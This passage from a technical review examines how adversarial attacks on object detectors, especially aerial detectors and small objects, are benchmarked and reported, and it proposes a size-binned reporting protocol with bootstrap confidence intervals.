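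Results from outside object detection suggest that no single measure is enough to compare the strength of perturbations. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) tests two versions of an attack on detectors of AI-generated images. At the same ε, their LPIPS was about 0.24 and 0.38, while SSIM was around 0.96 for both. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an LPIPS of 0.067 and an SSIM of 0.892 for changes of up to 8/255. These changes are fainter than the first paper's by LPIPS but stronger by SSIM. The images and perhaps the LPIPS networks differ, so this comparison has the same weakness as the others. In the second paper, a harmless two-pixel crop followed by resizing scored 0.074 on LPIPS, slightly worse than the attack.

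Even the abbreviations can be confusing. *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* (2025) measures visibility by the mean absolute perturbation and abbreviates it to MAP. Readers could mistake a low MAP, which means a faint attack, for a low mAP, which means a damaging one.

### Common tests for pixel-level attacks

Several groups have tried to replace these differing set-ups with a shared one, so far mainly for ground-level photographs. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues fixed the perturbation budget and the number of times an attack may query the detector, then reran published attacks on COCO. They reported the percentage drop in mAP because different trained copies of the same detector have different mAP on clean images.

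*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tests many detectors with PGD and a similar iterative attack at a budget of 8/255, using 0 to 20 steps of size 0.01. Each step is about a third of the budget, which avoids the oversized steps that made some earlier defences look strong. The benchmark uses only ground-level images, and its two general attacks cannot cover every way a detector fails.

The most recent of these is the February 2026 benchmark by Winter and colleagues. All its detectors are trained on COCO and tested on the same PASCAL VOC images. Besides mAP at an IoU of 0.5, it reports APloc, which merges all classes into one and so ignores wrong labels, and the classification success ratio (CSR), the share of labelled objects that the detector both finds and names correctly. These scores help separate localisation errors from classification errors, which mAP combines. When EBAD attacked YOLOv3,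 CSR fell by 51% but APloc by only 20%, because the detector still found most of the objects but mislabelled them.

The table shows the percentage drop in mAP for four of the seven detectors. EBAD and OSFD used YOLOv3 to compute the images in these columns, and CAA used YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN.

| Detector | CAA | EBAD | OSFD | Phantom Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 92.1% | 74.5% | 91.3% | 16.0% |
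| DETR | 54.7% | 53.9% | 89.5% | 18.4% |
| YOLOX | 10.6% | 12.1% | 84.3% | 19.1% |
| DINO | 3.8% | 4.5% | 27.3% | 2.3% |

CAA looks slightly stronger than OSFD on YOLOv3 but is far weaker on the other three detectors, so someone who tested only YOLOv3 could recommend the wrong attack. DINO, a recent transformer-based detector, appears very robust, but nobody computed these attacks on DINO itself, so its white-box robustness is unknown.

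The benchmark also has gaps. Winter and colleagues ran the attacks with default settings, so the attack budgets were unequal. They left out attacks that make objects vanish because no recent one had public code, although vanishing objects are the failure that matters most to someone counting vehicles from the air. Their table of APloc and CSR has identical rows for FCOS and Mask R-CNN. The Mask R-CNN row is probably the mistaken copy, because it is the only row where APloc is lower than the detector's mAP.

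The benchmark did expose a weakness in one attack that the attack's own paper had not. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (2025) introduced the attack, AFOG, and reported that it cuts mAP by a factor of up to 37.79, leaving under 3% of the clean value. Winter and colleagues tested AFOG on DETR, whose clean mAP was 80.3. The attack lowered mAP to 13.2 at the image size AFOG uses internally, but only to 66.6 after they resized the attacked images to their original dimensions. Aerial pipelines often resize images or tiles before detection, so an attack measured at one size may lose much of its effect at another.

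A comparable fixed set of pixel-level attacks for aerial detectors does not seem to exist. DIOR-A and DOTA-A provide shared images but no standard attacks. One obstacle is computing time. OSFD took 44 seconds per photograph in Winter and colleagues' tests, and at that rate one large satellite picture would take almost 15 hours. Winter and colleagues' scores would also need some adapting. APloc pools all objects, so on DOTA-v1.5, where most objects are small vehicles, it would be close to a small-vehicle score.

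Shared tests for patches have developed separately. Some are simulators, such as that of Lian and colleagues. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is a defence benchmark that runs 13 patch attacks against 11 defences.

### Arguments over a standard test

A fixed set of attacks becomes outdated. The defence AARD looked strong under the tests usual at the time, but Li and colleagues only had to reduce the attack's step size to make it fail. Under an official standard based on those earlier tests, AARD would have scored well.

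A fixed set of test attacks also encourages developers to tune their detectors to it. Winter and colleagues trained detectors on images from several attacks and tested them against the same attacks. They conclude that a mixture of strong attacks gives the best protection. That may be right, but a detector trained on the mixture has also seen more of the test attacks than one trained on a single attack. In *AdROD* (2026), which tests defences on road scenes, a detector trained on patches for people did noticeably worse against attacks on stop signs than one trained on patches for stop signs.

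A shared test suite can grow, and Zheng and colleagues plan to keep adding attacks and defences to theirs. Scores would then need a version number, as DOTA scores do, because results from before and after an update are not comparable. Any fixed suite also has limits, since Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks bypassed many of the 11 defences they tested. A standard suite therefore works best as a minimum. Failing it proves a weakness, but a detector that passes still needs testing against adaptive attacks.

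Without a common test, a paper can still make a sound comparison by running its own attack and its rivals under the same conditions. On the same 2,000 DIOR images, Sun and colleagues' attack lowered Faster R-CNN's score to 47.8, while RPAttack, an older method, lowered it to 53.2 despite altering nearly twice as many pixels. But RPAttack computes one change against two detectors at once, while the new attack targets only one, which may explain part of its lead.

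Researchers also have to get competing methods running. *PBCAT* (2025) compares its patch defence with several others, four of which were rebuilt from their published descriptions because no code was available. A poor score for one of these four may reflect the rebuilt version rather than the original method. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks on image classifiers, argues that separate evaluation in each study raises the risk of bias.

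The bias can also work against the new method. In its main comparison, *ARMOR* tests its own trained detector with a patch computed against that detector. It tests three of the rival defences, including PAD and SHIELD, with a patch computed against only the fine-tuned detector underneath them. A patch that also accounted for the defences might lower the rivals' scores further, so the comparison may understate *ARMOR*'s lead over them.

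*Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) states that comparing attacks at a single budget is unreliable even within one paper, and that a curve over several budgets also needs a numerical summary.

Some of the disagreement would disappear if researchers published the detector's boxes and confidences for every clean and attacked image. Anyone could then recompute AP at an IoU of 0.45 or 0.5, count the aircraft hidden at any confidence threshold, or apply a different definition of success. Differences in images, detectors and attacks would still require new experiments.

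## Reporting that exposes weakness on small objects

Even if testers all used the same attacks, publishing only one score per detector would hide failures on small objects. Reporting a few more numbers would reveal those failures, and an evaluation program can compute most of the numbers from boxes it already has.

### Two detectors with the same recall

Suppose a test set contains 9,000 small and 1,000 large objects, and two detectors process the attacked images.

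| Detector | Small objects found | Large objects found | All objects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,800 (20%) | 900 (90%) | 2,700 (27%) |
| B | 2,250 (25%) | 450 (45%) | 2,700 (27%) |

Both detectors have an overall recall of 27% because small objects make up 90% of the labels, so B's 5-point lead on them cancels its 45-point deficit on large ones. A is better for counting airliners, since it misses one in ten while B misses more than half. Both are poor at counting cars, though B is slightly better.

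Clean recall at each object size shows where the attack damaged each detector. If both detectors found 60% of the small objects and 95% of the large ones before the attack, A kept a third of the small objects it had found and almost all of the large ones. B kept 42% of its small objects and 47% of its large ones, so the attack hurt it about equally at both sizes. Overall retention is 43% for both detectors.

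### The protocol

A report that exposes such differences would contain the following:

1. Clean AP and AP under attack for every size bin, with the points lost and the retention side by side. Either measure can mislead by itself, as Li and colleagues' scores by size show.
2. Recall for every bin at a stated confidence threshold, with the number of false alarms per image. AP includes boxes too uncertain to appear on an operator's screen. The tester should choose the threshold on clean validation images and keep it under attack, because an operator who doesn't know about the attack would not lower it.
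3. The number of objects in every bin and the number of images that contain them. Without these counts, readers cannot tell whether a score rests on 10,000 vehicles or on 12.
4. Object sizes in pixels as the network receives them, with the factor by which the tester enlarged or shrank the images.
5. AP for the two or three classes with the smallest median size, which the tester should select before seeing any results. AP-S averages over classes and can hide a failure on one of them.
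6. The same breakdown for each corruption. Fog and sensor noise may affect small objects differently, and a benchmark average mixes them.
7. The same breakdown for an undefended version of the detector, if the paper proposes a defence.
8. An interval for every score, and the result of an attack aimed only at small objects.

Resizing complicates the fourth item because if two detectors enlarge images by different factors, their "16 to 32 pixel" bins contain different objects. The tester should then bin the objects once, by original size, and report each detector's enlargement factor.

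The size bins also have to suit the dataset. According to *Reviving the Discarded High-Resolution Feature for Transformer-Based Tiny Object Detection* (2026), 86% of the objects in AI-TOD-v2, an aerial image dataset, are smaller than 16 pixels and none is larger than 64. COCO's small bin would hold nearly all of them and its large bin none, so AP-S would add little information beyond the overall score.

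The case for the seventh item comes from image classification. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The adversarially trained models' clean accuracy was on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower, depending on the test, and papers on robust models seldom report this gap. For detectors, the drop in clean AP also depends on object size. The table shows the share of clean AP each detector kept after adversarial training with a robust backbone, calculated from Li and colleagues' scores on ground-level photographs.

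| Detector | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 62% | 73% | 77% |
| FCOS | 62% | 73% | 75% |
| DN-DETR | 64% | 75% | 80% |

All three lost more than a third of their clean AP on small objects and a quarter or less on large ones. A user who mainly needs to find small vehicles may decide that such a defence is not worth using, especially if attacks are rare.

### A model table

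All numbers in the next two tables are invented to show the layout. The hypothetical test uses PGD with 50 steps of 1/255 and a budget of 4/255 on 300 aerial images. Recall is the share of objects found at a confidence of at least 0.25, and brackets give 95% intervals.

| Size at network input | Objects (images) | Clean AP50 | AP50 under attack | Points lost | Retention | Recall, clean | Recall, attacked |
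|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–16 pixels | 14,200 (160) | 24.0 | 6.0 [4.4–7.8] | 18.0 | 25% | 31% | 5% |
| 16–32 pixels | 9,600 (210) | 48.0 | 21.6 [19.0–24.3] | 26.4 | 45% | 57% | 22% |
| 32–64 pixels | 3,100 (180) | 66.0 | 39.6 [36.1–43.2] | 26.4 | 60% | 74% | 45% |
| Over 64 pixels | 240 (22) | 70.0 | 49.0 [33.5–63.8] | 21.0 | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| All sizes | 27,140 (300) | 52.0 | 31.2 [28.6–33.9] | 20.8 | 60% | 46% | 16% |
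| Small vehicles only | 17,500 (190) | 40.0 | 14.0 [11.3–16.9] | 26.0 | 35% | 41% | 12% |

Under attack, the detector keeps 60% of its score overall but only 25% on the smallest objects. Measured by points lost, those objects would seem the least affected. In terms of recall, the detector found about 4,400 of the 14,200 smallest objects before the attack and about 710 after it. Overall recall falls from 46% to 16%, a much larger drop than in overall AP, because recall counts objects while AP averages over classes.

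A second table covers a corruption, here fog at one severity:

| Size at network input | Clean AP50 | AP50 in fog | Points lost | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–16 pixels | 24.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 50% |
| 16–32 pixels | 48.0 | 33.6 | 14.4 | 70% |
| 32–64 pixels | 66.0 | 52.8 | 13.2 | 80% |
| Over 64 pixels | 70.0 | 59.5 | 10.5 | 85% |

Under attack, the interval for objects over 64 pixels is about 30 points wide and contains the whole interval for the next smaller size bin. Readers therefore cannot conclude that detection is more robust to the attack for the largest objects than for medium ones.

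### Intervals from resampled images

Objects in the same image tend to succeed or fail together. If a car park lies in deep shade, the detector may miss all 200 cars in it, so those cars provide much less evidence than 200 cars in different places. For images with m objects each, the dependence widens the interval for recall by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ measures how similar the outcomes within an image are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if the detector finds either all of an image's objects or none.

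Suppose a detector finds 40% of 1,000 small objects. If each object comes from a different image, the 95% confidence interval is about 37% to 43%. If the objects come from 20 images with 50 objects each, and the within-image correlation ρ is 0.2, the interval is about 30% to 50%.

This problem is severe in aerial test sets because a few images hold a large share of the objects. AI-TOD-v2 has between 1 and 2,667 objects per image, with a mean of about 25 and a standard deviation of about 64. Given this mean and standard deviation, an object shares its image with about 190 others on average.

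The tester can take the dependence into account by resampling whole images, a form of the bootstrap:

1. Draw as many images as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some images appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Recompute every score on the drawn images, including clean AP, AP under attack and retention for each bin.
3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times and sort the results for each score. The values 2.5% from the bottom and 2.5% from the top are the ends of the 95% interval.

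Everingham, Eslami and colleagues (2013) used this method for average precision in *Assessing the Significance of Performance Differences on the PASCAL VOC Challenges*. In a robustness test, the clean, attacked and corrupted versions of each image have to be drawn together, so that each retention figure is calculated from the same scenes. *SPARC* (2026), a paper on matching images with text, keeps images and their corrupted versions together and draws 5,000 resamples.

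To compare two detectors, the tester calculates the difference between their scores in every resample and checks whether the interval for that difference includes zero. Everingham and colleagues explain that comparing two separate intervals is less informative. Resamples with harder images lower both scores, so the intervals can overlap even if one detector scores higher in every resample. In the 2012 detection contest, they often could not tell which of the best two entries for a class was better, and they warn against reading small gaps as real improvements.

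Li and colleagues redesigned DN-DETR with a larger backbone and a lighter detection part, and its AP under attack rose from 19.9 to 20.3. They describe the redesign as an improvement on all types of attacked images, which is true of the overall scores. But on small objects, AP under attack fell from 7.1 to 6.9 while clean AP rose from 13.4 to 14.4, so the share of clean AP kept under attack dropped from 53% to 48%. The 0.2-point fall may be chance, and a paired confidence interval over the 5,000 test images would show whether it is.

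For tiled images, the tester should resample the original photographs rather than the tiles, because neighbouring tiles show the same scene and often the same objects. If several photographs show the same harbour, it is better to resample by harbour. *ARMOR*'s main test set has 63 images from a single street camera, and resampling them cannot show how its detector would perform on another street.

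Small test sets produce wide intervals. *GenScale* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, compared a model's judgements of object size with people's on 185 images and found 61.1% agreement, with an interval from 56.3% to 66.1%. A quarter as many images would give an interval about twice as wide. The aircraft set in *ColorFD* has 100 images, and its objects range from about 30 by 30 to 300 by 300 pixels, so COCO's small bin would be almost empty.

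Resampling images can leave a rare bin empty. If all the bin's objects come from one image out of 200, about 37% of the resamples omit that image and have no score for the bin. If the objects are spread across three images, about 5% of the resamples have no score. An interval computed from the remaining resamples would overstate the precision, so the tester should report the counts without an interval. The method also treats the detector as fixed, and training the same design again could change its scores by more than the interval suggests.

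### Attacks aimed only at small objects

An ordinary attack raises the detector's total loss, and it may raise that loss more by disturbing a few large objects than by hiding many small ones. A change that hides a car may also conflict with one that hides the warehouse beside it. Dai's strongest attack on YOLOv4 left vehicles with a higher AP than a weaker attack did. The score for small objects under an ordinary attack is therefore not the lowest that an attack could cause.

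For a worst-case test, the attacker counts only the losses for small objects. If S is the set of small objects in the image and ℓⱼ the part of the loss that belongs to object j, the attacker solves

maximise Σ ℓⱼ(x + δ, y; Θ) over all j in S, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The attacker may still change the whole image, because a detector also uses an object's surroundings. After the attack, the tester reports recall and AP for each bin, as before.

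An attack designed for small objects should hide at least as many of them as an ordinary attack with the same budget, because it can make any change the ordinary attack can. If the detector still finds more small objects under the small-object attack, that attack's loss or search is inadequate, and the tester should report the lower figure from the ordinary attack. The usual convergence checks apply as well.

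A fair comparison between sizes also needs an attack aimed only at large objects. If only small objects face an attack made for them, they could look uniquely fragile because of the test design. A user worried about false alarms needs another version of the attack that creates small boxes on empty ground, because the formula above covers only objects that exist.

No published study seems to have run this test on aerial detectors, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend research on attacks and defences for small objects. Lei and colleagues had the closest aim, a patch that works better on people who appear small or medium-sized in the image, but they computed it from images with the patch on people of every size. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) cites two patch attacks on aerial detectors, from 2021 and 2022. Judging by their titles, these attacks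 adapt to scale or work on several scales, which is a different aim from finding the worst case for small objects. Lébé and colleagues' simulated runway images usually contain one tiny object each, so even an ordinary attack on them is nearly a small-object attack.

### Existing checklists and official guidance

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, published by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues in 2019, gives a well-known checklist for tests of this kind: an exact description of what the attacker can do, accuracy on clean images, a curve over several attack budgets, evidence that the attack converged, attacks adapted to the defence, and released code. The checklist is mainly for classifiers, which give each image one label, so it doesn't cover object size or confidence thresholds.

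Other items of the protocol have precedents in individual studies. Nguyen et al. and Li et al. break their scores down by object size, and Bunzel argues that papers should always report the gap in clean performance between a defended model and an undefended one. None of the three gives recall by size at a fixed threshold or the number of objects in each size bin.

Official guidance is more general. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) provides procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers tests during development. Jordan and Sparrow (2025), in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, explain that the department's instructions and manuals set requirements, while guidebooks go into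 more detail. Documents that cover every kind of AI system are unlikely to require AP for vehicles under 16 pixels. A buyer who needs that figure should write it into the detector's test plan and contract.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2024) also published four test frameworks, which cover the model, its human users, its integration into a larger system, and its operational use. AP by object size belongs in the model tests. Recall at the operator's threshold is relevant to both the model tests and the tests with human users.

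The office's test software programme, JATIC, is closer to aerial detection. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) limits JATIC to model testing, initially for image classification and object detection, and identifies a lack of tools for operationally realistic conditions as a main problem. If such software reported results by object size by default, testers would not need to remember a checklist.

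### Costs and objections

Breaking results down by object size adds almost no computing time, because the tester computes the breakdown from boxes that the detector has already produced. Resampling also adds little, because the program matches boxes to labels once per image and then repeats only the sorting and averaging.

Running a small-object and a large-object attack as well as an ordinary one triples the attack time. For a large satellite picture, the time rises from about 13 minutes to nearly 40 at the speed of Dai and colleagues' attack, and from almost 15 hours to almost two days at OSFD's speed. In sparse scenes, the tester can save time by skipping tiles without small objects in the small-object attack, but those tiles still need attacks that create false alarms.

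Testers can also attack a random sample of images. Nguyen and colleagues used 500 of COCO's 5,000 validation images to test 49 pairs of detectors. Using a tenth of the images makes confidence intervals about three times as wide as they would be on the full set. DETR lost 8.0% of its mAP to the attack computed on DETR itself and between 7.2% and 8.8% to attacks computed on six other detectors. The white-box attack should have done the most damage, so either it was too weak or 500 images are too few to rank attacks this close together. Confidence intervals would have helped readers judge which explanation is right. A tester who samples should choose the images before running any attack and include enough images with objects in the rarer bins.

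A paper with five detectors, four size bins and several disturbances would produce hundreds of numbers, most of which can go in a data file. The main text needs only the overall score, the score for one small-object bin and the number of objects in that bin. The tester should name the bin in advance, because picking the worst one afterwards tends to select a bin with few objects, where chance produces the most extreme scores.

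Bins also differ between datasets, and an object of 20 pixels may be a car in one and a ship in another. Bin edges at 8, 16, 32, 64 and 96 pixels would let readers reconstruct both COCO's and AI-TOD's bins, if everyone measures area the same way. Readers can calculate the exact recall for merged bins if they have the number of objects in each bin. In the opening example, 20% of 9,000 and 90% of 1,000 give 27% of 10,000. AP can't be combined this way because it depends on how the boxes from all the bins rank against each other, so the tester would have to recompute it from the saved boxes. Bins in metres on the ground would also allow comparisons between sensors, but only for images with a known ground resolution.
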